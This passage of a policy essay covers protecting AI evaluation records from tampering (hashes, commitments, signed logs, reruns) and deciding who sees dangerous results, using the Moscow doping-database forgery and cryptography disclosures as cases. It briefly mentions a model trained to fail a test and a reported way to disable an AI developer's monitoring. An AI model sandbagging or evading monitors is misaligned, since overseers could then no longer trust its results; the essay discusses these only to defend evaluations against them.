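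| 1–9 January 2019 | Deletion of 19,982 files and folders |
| 8 January | Replacement of the database with an earlier version, with the system clock set back to May 2015 |
| 9 January | Deletion of the databases for 2008 to 2011 |
| 16 January | Overwriting of empty space on another server, while WADA's team was still copying |

On 8 January somebody tried to return the clock to the correct date, mixed up the day and the month, and set it to 1 August 2019.

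The laboratory's system administrator said in a written statement that this was maintenance, but he did not appear for cross-examination. Russian experts had said the backups were deleted to free disk space, although 93% of the disk was already free. RUSADA never suggested that an outsider had got into the laboratory, which Russia's Investigative Committee had secured in 2016.

Somebody had also forged messages between laboratory staff. WADA's experts compared the whistleblower's copy with the 2019 database and found three rewritten messages, ten new ones and 25 missing ones. In July 2013, for example, Kudryavtsev had sent his colleague Sobolevsky a one-line note saying he would soon hand something over. In the 2019 version, Sobolevsky was the sender and Rodchenkov the recipient, and the note described a scheme to make samples look dirty so that athletes would pay.

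CAS called the forgery "breathtaking in its audacity", and WADA (2021) concluded that it was meant to support the Russian claim that Rodchenkov had been running a private extortion business. Some of the missing messages incriminated Kudryavtsev, who was by then a witness against Rodchenkov.

### What the earlier copy added

RUSADA objected that nobody could verify the whistleblower's copy. The objection had some force, since the copy came from a confidential source and WADA withheld some of the files to protect that person. WADA's experts answered it by recovering deleted fragments from the Moscow disks. The original wording of the three rewritten messages survived in those fragments and matched the whistleblower's copy.

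The forgers also made technical mistakes. When they changed the time of a message, its number no longer fitted the sequence. The forged message about payments was too long for the space that held Kudryavtsev's one-line note, so the database stored it in two pieces. One of RUSADA's experts admitted he could not explain how the older messages had got into the deleted space unless they were genuine.

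CAS found that the manipulation was proven even without the copy. But CAS relied on the copy for its findings on the other 35 messages, and the copy would have mattered far more if the forgers had wiped the disks properly. RUSADA later announced that it would not challenge the award.

A seal keeps out only people who lack the tools or time to open it, and a host government has both. A copy held by someone else is a stronger check because the forger cannot reach it and may not know that it exists. WADA's copy would have been an even stronger check with a reliable date, because WADA could prove that it had the copy in October 2017 but not that the copy accurately recorded the database as it was in 2015.

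An outside copy is also useless if the tester falsifies the data before sending it. ADAMS was outside Russia's control, but the Moscow laboratory entered false results into it. In one case described by McLaren, the laboratory's own database showed a ratio of 6.7 between two natural steroids, which is strong evidence of doping, while ADAMS showed a normal 1.3. The copy therefore has to leave the building as soon as the instrument produces the data, before anyone can edit it.

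### Signed data from nuclear monitoring stations

The network that monitors compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty comes close to this. When complete, it will have 337 facilities around the world that detect explosions or sample the air for radioactive particles and send their data to a centre in Vienna. Many are on the territory of states that might one day want to hide a test.

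Stations protect their data with digital signatures. Each station has a secret number, called a private key, and a matching public key that anyone may know. It computes a hash of its data and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The signature is checked in Vienna with the public key, and the check fails if even one reading has changed on the way.

*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, recommended this method for all critical stations. A single secret key shared by everyone would be simpler, but any government that could check the data could also forge it.

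Signatures create the new problem of managing the keys. Craft, in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, argues that the network needs a trusted system for generating and distributing keys. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* advertised a course in April 2026 where operators would learn to create keys and install certificates.

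A host state could still shake the ground beside a seismometer or cut off its power, and the station would sign whatever it recorded. But instruments in other countries also detect large explosions, and the treaty's member states can obtain the raw data. The host state would have to falsify readings from instruments it does not control, or explain why its own station stopped sending data at that moment.

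### Where someone could alter an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation depends on a chain of files, and a change to any of them can change the result.

| Point | Possible alteration | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer submits a weaker model than the one it releases | Matching hashes of the weights at the test and at release; a repeat of some questions after release |
| Questions and answers | Someone replaces hard tasks or changes the answer key | A hash of the full set, published before the test |
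| Scoring code | Someone makes the program reject correct answers | A hash of the code; separate marking of the same transcripts |
| Logs | Someone deletes the runs in which the model succeeded | Numbered, linked entries and a copy held elsewhere |
| Final report | Someone lowers a score or removes a warning | Signatures on the approved version; comparison with the logs |

A very small change to the scoring code can distort test results while leaving the questions and logs untouched. The correct answer in AISI's Zero Energy test was a password hash, which usually consists of digits and the letters a to f. If someone changed the scoring program to treat "A" and "a" as different characters, it could reject correct answers.

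The record should also include the test settings, such as time limits, available tools and whether the safeguards were on, because changing them can make a score misleading even when every file is genuine. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to solve Zero Energy, so a ten-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

### Hash commitments

Several of the checks in the table use a hash commitment, a short published code that identifies a file's exact content without revealing it. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. Even similar files have completely different codes. For example, the code for the single character "4" begins with 4b227777, and the code for "5" begins with ef2d127d. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code.

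Before a test, an evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of its question set, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. If the evaluator later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Changing even one comma in the file would produce a mismatch.

Short files need more care because anyone can guess their contents and check each guess against the published hash. Suppose a model scores 5 per cent, and the evaluator wants to commit to that score before it can release the report. If it publishes the hash of "5", anyone can find the score by hashing the whole numbers from 0 to 100 until one matches.

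The solution is to add a long random value before hashing. If *s* is the score, *r* is the random value and ‖ means that one follows the other, the published code is

*C* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *s*).

With 256 random bits, *r* has 2²⁵⁶ possible values (about 10⁷⁷), far too many to try. To reveal the score, the evaluator publishes *r* and *s*, and anyone can check that they produce *C*.

The evaluator needs a new random value for every score. If it used the same one twice, revealing the first score would again let anyone find the second by trying all 101 possible scores. The evaluator must also keep each value safe, because nobody can verify the commitment without it.

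A dishonest evaluator could publish 101 commitments, one for each possible score, and later reveal whichever one suited it. Each test therefore needs an agreed number of commitments, and the evaluator has to account for all of them.

An evaluator can also commit to 200 questions with one code and later reveal a single question. It hashes each question with its own random value, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one code is left. To prove a question belonged to the set, it reveals the question, its random value and at most eight other codes, from which anyone can recompute the final one. Eight are enough because eight rounds of pairing can combine up to 256 questions.

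Commitments also help when a contract requires an evaluator to destroy dangerous transcripts. The evaluator can delete the transcript and keep its hash and random value. If someone disputes the score, the developer can produce its own copy, and the evaluator can confirm that it is the same file. This fails if the developer has lost its copy or says that it has.

### Signed logs and public records

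The administrator in Moscow could delete entries from the command log because each entry was independent of the others. In a linked log, each entry includes the hash of the previous one. If someone removes entry 40, the hash stored in entry 41 no longer matches the entry before it.

Someone with full control of the machine could remove entry 40 and recompute every later code. If the machine sends its latest code to another organisation every hour, an intruder can rewrite no more than the last hour of entries without being caught. The other organisation should record the time by its own clock, since the machine's clock may be wrong, as it was in Moscow. Signing each entry with a key that the administrator cannot use makes forgery even harder.

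*AI Integrity*, by the US think tank IAPS, calls for tamper-proof logs at AI developers and describes such defences as underdeveloped. It focuses on secret changes to models, but the same logs could protect test results.

If nobody trusts any one organisation to keep the codes, the evaluator can put them in an append-only public record, where people can add entries but cannot remove them without others noticing. Web browsers already rely on such records to detect false website certificates. The record combines its entries in pairs, like the 200 questions above, so about 20 codes are enough to prove that a particular entry is among a million. The operator could still show different versions to different visitors, so independent observers need to compare the final codes they receive.

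Public entries can reveal information even if nobody can read the files behind them. A new code from AISI in the week before a major model release would suggest that AISI had just tested that model. An evaluator could hide this by publishing one code every day, whether or not it had run a test.

### A second person and a second run

Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after two people sign it. At Sochi, one employee had sole access to the B bottles. Requiring a colleague to be present might only have added another person to the conspiracy. However, the swappers did wait for the foreign staff to leave, so the second person should come from a different organisation. For an AI test, one person at the evaluator and one at a government institute could both sign the final report and any change to the answer key.

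The second organisation needs to see enough of the material to know what it is signing, which gives hackers one more place to steal it from. Its signature adds no protection if a tired official signs everything without checking.

If another body repeats a test, its result doesn't depend on the original records. At the Sochi Olympics, the B bottles, which held the backup urine samples, gave no such protection because they were in the same building as the A bottles and the same people swapped the urine in both. For an AI safety test, another institute can run the model on its own machines or through its own account, and score the answers with its own code.

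Large alterations would then stand out, but small ones might not. Suppose an intruder lowers AISI's score of 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy, and another institute repeats the test and gets 12 out of 12. If both scores were genuine and the model's true success rate was the same each time, its failures would be scattered at random over all 24 runs. For *f* failures, the chance that all of them fall in the first 12 runs is

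C(12, *f*) / C(24, *f*),

where C(*n*, *f*) is the number of ways to choose *f* runs out of *n*.

| AISI's score after the alteration | Chance of such a split without tampering |
|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 24% |
| 8 of 12 | 4.7% |
| 6 of 12 | 0.7% |
| 2 of 12 | 0.003% |

Luck would almost never explain a fall to two successes, but a fall to ten would look normal. If a release decision depends on a small difference, the signed logs are the better check. Both institutes would also get the same wrong answer if the developer gave them the same weakened model.

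### What a signature leaves open

A signature shows that a record has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the measurement was correct. The Sochi laboratory could have signed an accurate report that a bottle contained clean urine. Signed logs of the Zero Energy test would still have contained the effects of its router error. If a developer trained a model to fail the test, the record of its failure would also be genuine.

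*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a program hashed an AI agent's result and combined the hash with a fresh random number from the person checking the result. A simulated security chip then signed the combination together with a description of the machine's state. All four test cases came out as planned. The signature tied one result to one state of the machine, but it did not cover the text the model generated along the way. The experiment used a single computer and no real security chip, so it provides little evidence about resistance to a capable attacker.

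Running the model again may not settle a dispute over a transcript, even with deliberate randomness turned off. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. AI chips split sums among many processors and may add the parts in a different order each time. A tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. Because a rerun may produce a different transcript even if nobody tampered with the original, the evaluator has to compare success rates instead.

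### Proposals for AI, and how far they have got

Signing is routine in nuclear monitoring but seems to be rare in AI evaluation. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines evaluation services from three large vendors, including Amazon and Google, and finds that none signs its results. It rates ordinary reports as ready for use and cryptographically verifiable ones as still needing research. These services are sold to businesses, so the finding does not rule out private signing arrangements between a government institute and a developer.

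*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a new open protocol for testing AI agents that has the same gap. Its current release produces unsigned files that anyone who handles them could edit. Planned additions include signatures and hashes that identify the test and the version of the agent. Another planned feature would store the expected answers as commitments, so that the developer's team could not read them. These would need random values even more than commitments to percentages do, because a multiple-choice answer may have only four possibilities. They would not help if the questions and answers had leaked from somewhere else.

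The most complete design, in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), is for a public agency that uses a language model to judge grant applications. The agency first publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, marking rubric, prompt and software. The system then runs in a secure enclave, and an independent body checks the enclave's attestation report against the list. This design would also suit AISI's tests of chemical and biological knowledge, because a small change to the marking rubric could alter every score.

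It is harder to prove that the public gets the model that passed the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives very little weight to results that developers report about themselves. In June 2025 it estimated that using enclaves to match a model's hash across training, testing and public use was one to four years away. Google DeepMind's enclave pilot 14 months later covered only testing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove that a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training.

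Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, place the best current audits at the lowest of four assurance levels, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, and only the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. The levels cover a company's entire safety practice, so an evaluator with excellent records of one test could still be at the lowest level.

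Hash commitments don't have to wait for any of this, because they need only free software and a public place to post a 64-character hash. An evaluator could post the hash of its report on the day it finishes testing, even if it and the developer have not yet agreed on who may read the report.

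## Deciding who may see a dangerous result

An evaluator and a developer will find it easier to agree on who may read a report if they first divide it into parts. Hardly anyone needs the whole report, and many people need only one sentence of it. A legislator who wants to know whether a model can break into a company network does not need to see the commands it ran.

### One report in six parts

The first five examples in the table come from AISI's Zero Energy test, and the last comes from METR's attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring.

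| Part | Example | Who needs it | What a hostile state would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline finding | A model can break into a defended company network without help | The public, legislators, companies with similar networks | Confirmation that the approach works |
| Score | 12 of 12 runs, a median of 15.4 hours and $168 | The same people, and whoever decides on release | A comparison with its own models, and the price of an attack |
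| Task description | The network's layout, the starting point, the goal | Other evaluators, to judge whether the test was realistic | Help in training a model to pass or fail the test |
| Transcripts | Every command in a successful run | A few reviewers; the makers of any software the model broke | An attack to copy |
| Method used to draw out the capability | Prompts, tools, scaffolding | The developer, and institutes that repeat the test | More ability from models it already has |
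| Safeguard weakness | A way to disable monitoring | The team that can repair it | Use of a model that the developer thinks it has restricted |

A low score means little to readers who don't know how hard the testers tried. Evaluators can mostly solve this problem by publishing how many attempts the model had, how long each lasted and whether the safeguards were on, while withholding the technique they used. Those figures would hardly help a thief, whereas the technique might work on any similar model the thief had.

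Even the headline can give something away. A research group that knows a problem has a solution will spend more on looking for it.

### What AISI and Anthropic publish and withhold

AISI has become more open over time. In February 2024 it announced that it would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and would publish only a selection of results. That May it released scores for five models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. In its account of Zero Energy, it names the models and gives the number of runs, the cost, the layout of the network and its own router error. AISI had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, but has published separate reports on only some of them.

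Anthropic publishes more about some dangers than others. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), published with the model, describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Graders gave plans written with the model's help an average score of 63 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for plans written with only the internet. Anthropic published these scores but not the plans. It published no results on nuclear weapons risk. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests the model for this risk and gives Anthropic only general measures and guidance, so the government knows more than Anthropic about the model's nuclear capabilities.

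Anthropic disclosed flaws in its monitoring but left out the instructions for exploiting them. This seems sensible, because readers learn that the safeguard is weak without learning how to defeat it.

### Five ways to release a finding

Publishing everything lets the most people check the finding and act on it. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on encryption that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped to develop. One targeted HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme. According to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*, HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day. The other targeted a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects a large share of the world's data. A cryptographer explained a day later, in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), that this attack mattered much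 less than it sounded, because it covered 7 rounds of scrambling, the real cipher has at least 10, and other people had attacked 7 rounds before. Anyone alarmed by the words "attack on AES" could read that explanation. Full publication is a bad choice when nobody can repair the damage, as with a workable route to a chemical weapon.

Publishing with parts removed suits most capability reports. However, the removed parts may contain the evidence, leaving readers unable to test the conclusion. A skilled reader can also use the surrounding text to work out some of what was removed.

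Developers of ordinary software usually fix a flaw before they publish it. In October 2026 an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main bitcoin program, and the developers released a patch before they told the public. This works when a repair takes weeks, but replacing a country's encryption takes much longer. An order that President Trump signed in June gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to encryption that can resist quantum computers, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). A researcher who waited for agencies to finish would keep a weakness in the old encryption secret for up to nine years, and somebody else would probably find it before then.

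If a flaw affects a dozen companies, the finder can tell only them. But someone has to draw up the list, and a company left off it won't know it is exposed. If a flaw affects nearly everyone who uses the internet, telling those affected amounts to a slow public announcement that unfairly reaches some people before others.

A finder could instead tell only a government, which has secure rooms and can order its own departments to act. But some of the agencies that protect codes also break them, and they may prefer to keep a weakness for their own use. A weakness they keep can also leak. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool for breaking into Windows computers that, according to Microsoft, came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Within a month, somebody had built it into WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted British hospitals. The US and British governments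 blamed North Korea.

### The lattice papers

In late 2026, two sets of cryptography findings became known within days of each other, and the people who held them made nearly opposite choices about who could see the details.

Anthropic's finding concerned lattice encryption, which hides a message in a problem about a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. To read the message without the key, an attacker has to find a grid point close to a given position, and nobody knows a fast way to do that, even with a quantum computer. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST published in 2024, depend on similar problems in "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity keeps the keys short.

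Using unreleased Claude models, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that beats earlier attacks on some structured lattices, but only when the keys are far larger than anyone uses. A designer can strengthen a system built on these lattices by enlarging the blocks that make up the lattice or by adding more. The new algorithm gains its advantage as the blocks grow. NIST's standards fix the block size at 256 and add blocks instead, so the attack is much slower than existing ones on real keys. Three independent researchers told NPR that the attack would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

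Before publishing, Anthropic gave drafts to the US government and to outside cryptographers, many of whom belong to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group had the drafts from 16 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Bitcoin Hit $58K On “AI Broke Encryption” Panic* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* cites people briefed on the research, who said the findings came up at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that month. News of the findings spread after the meeting.

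On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies would soon announce a theoretical breakthrough that posed no immediate threat to systems in use. Two days later, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's website without explanation. The site listed a "forthcoming" statement, and many people took this for a warning, according to Free Press Journal's *Has AI Cracked Banking & Bitcoin Encryption?* (2026). Weis then said the group was independent and he was only sharing the link. By Monday 30 November, Elon Musk was repeating a rumour that somebody had broken RSA, an older method that protects much of the web, and Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing the matter. Bitcoin touched $58,013 that afternoon, about 25% below its price at the start of the month. It had been falling before the rumours began, so they can explain only part of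 the drop.

That morning another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, had tried to calm things down. He wrote that he had an advance copy of the paper and that the result did not concern RSA. He posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could prove this later. Within an hour, a security researcher named Michael Debono had found a matching title. Freedom Bunker does not explain how Debono did it, and he may already have known some of the wording. If Kobeissi had added a secret random value before hashing, Debono could not have confirmed the title, even if he had known some of the wording.

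Anthropic released four papers that evening, which largely ended the argument about RSA because anyone could see that the papers were about something else. CIRG initially judged that the attack fell far short of breaking the NIST standards. The group still recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics, and it expected others to improve the attack soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

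The content of the papers was nearly harmless, and most of the trouble came from people knowing that a secret existed without knowing what it was. One remedy would have been to publish a harmless headline on the day the drafts went out, though that might not have been enough, since Aaronson had said much the same thing on 27 November and the rumours got worse. A shorter delay would probably have helped more, because the two weeks were only for checking the mathematics and nobody had anything to repair.

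Someone with an advance copy of a result that people believe could break bank encryption might also be tempted to trade shares on it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.5% that Monday, though The Wall Street Journal gives no reason for the rise.

### The discoveries nobody has published

The US warnings about encryption, mentioned earlier in connection with stolen files, came in two statements on Wednesday 2 December. In one, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In the other, the NSA alone warned operators of military and intelligence networks of a "significant threat" and told them to "immediately accelerate" the move to new standards.

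The two statements are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate or widespread. The audiences also differ. A spy agency may have to keep its files secret for decades, while most shoppers' card numbers expire in a few years. But readers had no technical details to reconcile the statements with, so each could choose the tone they preferred.

Nobody has established a link between this warning and Anthropic's papers, though they came out two days apart. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA's guidance also leaves the lattice standards in place, which would be odd if the agency were worried about an attack on them.

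| | Anthropic's lattice papers | The undisclosed discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic, with unreleased Claude models | More than one AI company; officials have not said which |
| What they affect | Future security of some lattice schemes | "Some cryptographic systems currently in use" |
| What the public can read | Four papers and CIRG's assessment | Two official statements and the NSA's guidance |
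| Danger at present | None in practice, according to Anthropic and the reviewers | None that is "immediate and widespread", according to the agencies |

Before it issued its public warning, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to New York Times and Financial Times reports summarised in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026). Small, closed teams were to do any further work, in close coordination with the agency. The NSA and the two companies have neither confirmed nor denied this. The NSA has reportedly also been using AI to check encryption standards for months and keeping the results to itself.

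Secrecy did not keep markets calm. On 3 December bitcoin fell by more than 8% to about $51,000, its largest one-day drop in two years (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call*). Digital currencies lost about $200 billion in value that day (The Standard, *Fear AI could break encryption sends investors chasing quantum-safe assets*). The agencies' wording was not the only cause, because Amazon, Anthropic, Apple and other companies had issued their own warning the previous evening. Still, the official assurance did not persuade many traders. Christopher Smith, who profits from the fear because his company makes a token it advertises as quantum-safe, complained correctly that the NSA "hasn't specified what the risk is".

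The agencies may still have been right not to publish. If the discovery does weaken a system in use, the details could help an attacker long before most users had replaced it. The agencies might have been able to disclose only which family of methods was affected and roughly how much computing an attack would need. But even that could help a rival work out where to look, and an outsider can't judge how much it would help.

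### What governments receive

Companies volunteered the cryptography findings. In other cases, they are required to send results to a public office or have agreed to do so. Each arrangement adds to a store of material from several companies.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the most disclosure. A developer that has signed it gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report includes evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any transcript that materially changed the developer's understanding of a risk. The developer may redact passages only where national security law requires it. Any public version can be a summary without sensitive details.

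The AI Office can therefore end up with the parts of a report that most need protection. Suppose ten developers each release three such models a year and run 20 evaluations on each. With five samples per evaluation, the office would receive 3,000 transcripts a year, most of them unremarkable, from companies that would never show them to one another. The AI Act's rules on confidentiality, security and deletion cover this material. The Code also allows developers to submit reports through a secure channel that the office specifies.

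California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to send less to the state. Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if it puts lives in imminent danger. The office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know and protect them from unauthorised access, and they are exempt from the state's public-records law. After weighing the risks, the office may pass reports on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, though each transfer creates another copy.

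Much less is known about the US testing agreements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as voluntary. Under the August 2024 agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic give a federal institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The government announced the agreements but does not appear to have published them, so outsiders cannot tell which results the centre keeps, for how long, or whether it may share them with the NSA. General federal information security rules apply to the centre, as they do to any agency.

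### The reported breaches of US agencies

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were probably behind recent breaches of computer systems at the CIA, the FBI and the US Department of Agriculture. Officials told the newspaper that the hackers had used ARTEX, an AI tool that automates attacks. A Chinese engineer had released it that summer for defensive use, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. The FBI had warned in November that intruders in some other ARTEX attacks had obtained high-level access in under three hours.

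Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* sets out important limits to the report. The CIA system was unclassified and used for analysing public information. Investigators had not established whether the hackers took anything particularly sensitive. The FBI has not publicly connected ARTEX with these break-ins or blamed China for them, and the Chinese embassy rejected the accusation. Nobody has reported that AI test results were on any of the systems.

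The case weakens the assumption that a document is safe once a government has it, though it doesn't show that a government office has lost a capability report. The FBI has far more experience of Chinese hackers than a state emergency office does, yet the reports suggest that somebody got into a system connected with the FBI's national crime database. ARTEX typically tries known flaws that the owner hasn't patched, so prompt updates would stop many of these attacks. An agency that is slow to install updates is therefore a poor place to keep transcripts, even if it has strict rules on who may read them.

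A regulator can reduce the risk by having its staff read the sensitive samples on the developer's system and take away only their notes and a hash of each file. But the regulator would then depend on the developer to keep the files, and the developer could see which passages interested the inspectors. I would use this arrangement only for the few transcripts that could help someone cause serious harm, and let the regulator hold the rest.

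### The case against secrecy

Chris Peikert, a cryptographer and a member of CIRG, argued in November that AI companies should publish more, including their failures. If a model has attacked a widely used cipher for a month and made no progress, that is a reason to trust the cipher, but only the company knows about it unless it publishes the result. Peikert wrote that the lack of such information "does real damage", because it confuses decisions about which schemes to trust and could lead people to abandon sound ones. He also wants academic cryptographers to have access to the strongest models and enough computing time to test them.

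His argument also applies to dangerous-capability tests, but their failures can be more sensitive. A failed attack on a cipher usually reveals nothing useful, whereas a list of the weapons tasks that a model failed may show an attacker which steps still need a human expert. Evaluators could still publish failures from most cyber and general tests at little risk.

A developer may also have self-interested reasons to call a result sensitive. It may want to hide that its safeguards failed, or that it released a model after a worrying test. It may also want the publicity that comes from hinting at a discovery too dangerous to describe. Under SB 53, the developer decides what to remove from its public documents for security reasons. It must describe the type of material removed and justify the removal, as far as security allows. It must also keep the full version for five years, which makes a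 later investigation possible if someone has a reason to start one.

Defenders of secrecy reply that a vetted outsider can read the full result and report whether it is sound. The lattice papers are the best evidence for this. CIRG has 21 members from universities and companies, who take part in a personal capacity. They read the drafts, and their verdict came out with the papers. But all four papers were available to the public, so people could check both Anthropic and the reviewers. Reviewers have a strong reason to be careful when they know that everyone will soon see the same pages.

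The undisclosed discovery is a harder case. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", as quoted in Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. He has the expertise to judge and doesn't work for the companies, so his statement makes it much less likely that the discovery is a mistake or marketing. But a bank can't use his statement to decide which system to replace first. His agency works closely with the NSA, so the two may be relying on the same analysis.

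Reviewing a result can also take longer than producing it. Coin Insider reports that Claude needed about a week to develop its attack on the weakened AES, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct. At that rate, reviewers would be the bottleneck even if they did nothing else. Capability results are also harder to review than mathematical proofs, which contain everything needed to check them. To check a model's score, a reviewer has to read the transcripts and, if the score is low, run the model again with a better method. A reviewer who has the report but no access to the model can confirm little more than that the report is internally consistent.

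A vetted reader is therefore a useful substitute for publication only if someone other than the developer chooses the reader, and the reader has access to the model and the right to say publicly that a summary is misleading. The developer should also publish a list of what it has withheld. Each entry would give the type of material, the reason for withholding it, the event that will end the secrecy, the name of the outsider who has read it and a hash of the file.

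Including its monitoring flaws in such a list would have carried almost no risk for Anthropic, since it had already admitted that they existed. Including the cryptography discovery would be riskier, because the type of material is itself a clue. A dishonest developer can also leave an embarrassing result off the list, and then no outside reader will know to ask for it unless an insider speaks up.

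## Protecting whistleblowers and their channels

An insider who speaks up may need protection for years afterwards. Yuliya Stepanova, an 800-metre runner, and her husband Vitaly Stepanov, a former employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, exposed state-sponsored doping in Russian athletics in 2014. By the summer of 2016 their names were widely known in sport, but they were hiding in the United States and few people knew where.

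That August somebody used a stolen password to open Stepanova's account in ADAMS. WADA (2016) announced on 13 August that it had detected the intruder through routine monitoring, locked the account and told her. AP's *Stepanova* (2016) reported that hackers had also got into the couple's email. That might explain the stolen password, since websites usually send password-reset links by email. She may instead have typed her password into a fake login page, since Sky Sports' *Russian doping whistleblower Yulia Stepanova's records illegally accessed* reported that other ADAMS users had received fake WADA messages asking for their logins.

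### An address in a database

An athlete's whereabouts record in ADAMS gives a time and place for each day, and Saudi Gazette's *Stepanova* notes that the database also holds phone numbers and addresses. Athletes file their whereabouts up to three months ahead, so an intruder could learn where Stepanova would sleep the following week. She had to keep filing because she still hoped to compete.

She told journalists that the only reason to break into such an account was "to find out your exact location", Global News reported. Another possible reason was to steal medical records, since Russian hackers published athletes' records from ADAMS a month later.

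According to DW, WADA did not disclose which of her data the intruder had seen, but she had reason not to wait to find out. Two former senior officials of Russia's anti-doping agency had died within two weeks of each other that February. The South China Morning Post mentioned the deaths as background to her fears, though nobody has shown that the officials were killed.

The family moved to another home. Stepanova admitted that this would probably not stop somebody determined to harm them, and added that they had a small child, Business Insider reported.

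WADA's alarm worked, but locking the account could not protect an address the intruder had already seen. It would have been safer to keep her whereabouts out of ADAMS. One trusted officer could have held them on paper, with only that officer's phone number in the database. A regulator that promises to protect an AI whistleblower has to consider similar records, such as travel bookings and expense claims. These often contain a home address, but few people would regard them as part of a whistleblower channel.

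### What WADA changed

WADA had handled some earlier reports badly. In December 2012 the Russian discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova emailed the agency about state-run doping. The New York Times reported in 2016 that WADA had forwarded her email to Russian sports officials, the people she was accusing. When the Stepanovs approached WADA, it still had no power to run its own investigations, and a WADA official put them in touch with a German journalist.

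Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of the Moscow laboratory, had designed a mixture of steroids for Russian athletes and helped to run the bottle swaps at Sochi, so he could describe details of the scheme that no runner could have known. He left Russia in November 2015, told his story to the New York Times in May 2016 and then went into hiding under American protection. Russia brought criminal charges against him. His opponents could also easily attack his credibility by pointing to his own part in the cheating and, later, to the forged messages in the Moscow database.

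WADA launched a reporting platform called Speak Up!, with a website and a phone app, on 10 March 2017 (WADA, 2017). According to its announcement, republished by Infobae (2021), whistleblowers had triggered both of WADA's big investigations into Russian doping. WADA calls anyone who reports misconduct an informant, and uses "whistleblower" only for an informant who has signed an agreement with WADA that sets out what each side owes the other (European Olympic Committees, *New WADA "Speak Up" Platform for Reporting Doping Violations*, 2017). This lets WADA accept a tip from a stranger without promising that person the kind of help the Stepanovs needed.

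The platform came with stricter limits on who could know about a report. Craig Reedie, then WADA's president, said his investigators did not tell him what they were doing, and he approved, according to Baldwin (2017), in *Doping*. Reedie was also a member of the International Olympic Committee, which had an interest in the outcome of doping cases. He said that several whistleblowers had come forward in the platform's first weeks. That suggests people were willing to use it, but it doesn't show that the platform could keep out the GRU.

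### From the insider's laptop to the investigator's desk

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer discovers that a manager has lowered a score in a dangerous-capability report, and she wants to tell a regulator. She can reveal herself before she contacts one. Her employer's software may record every file she opens, page she prints and search she makes on her work laptop. The company may also log any questions she asks its own AI model about whistleblower law.

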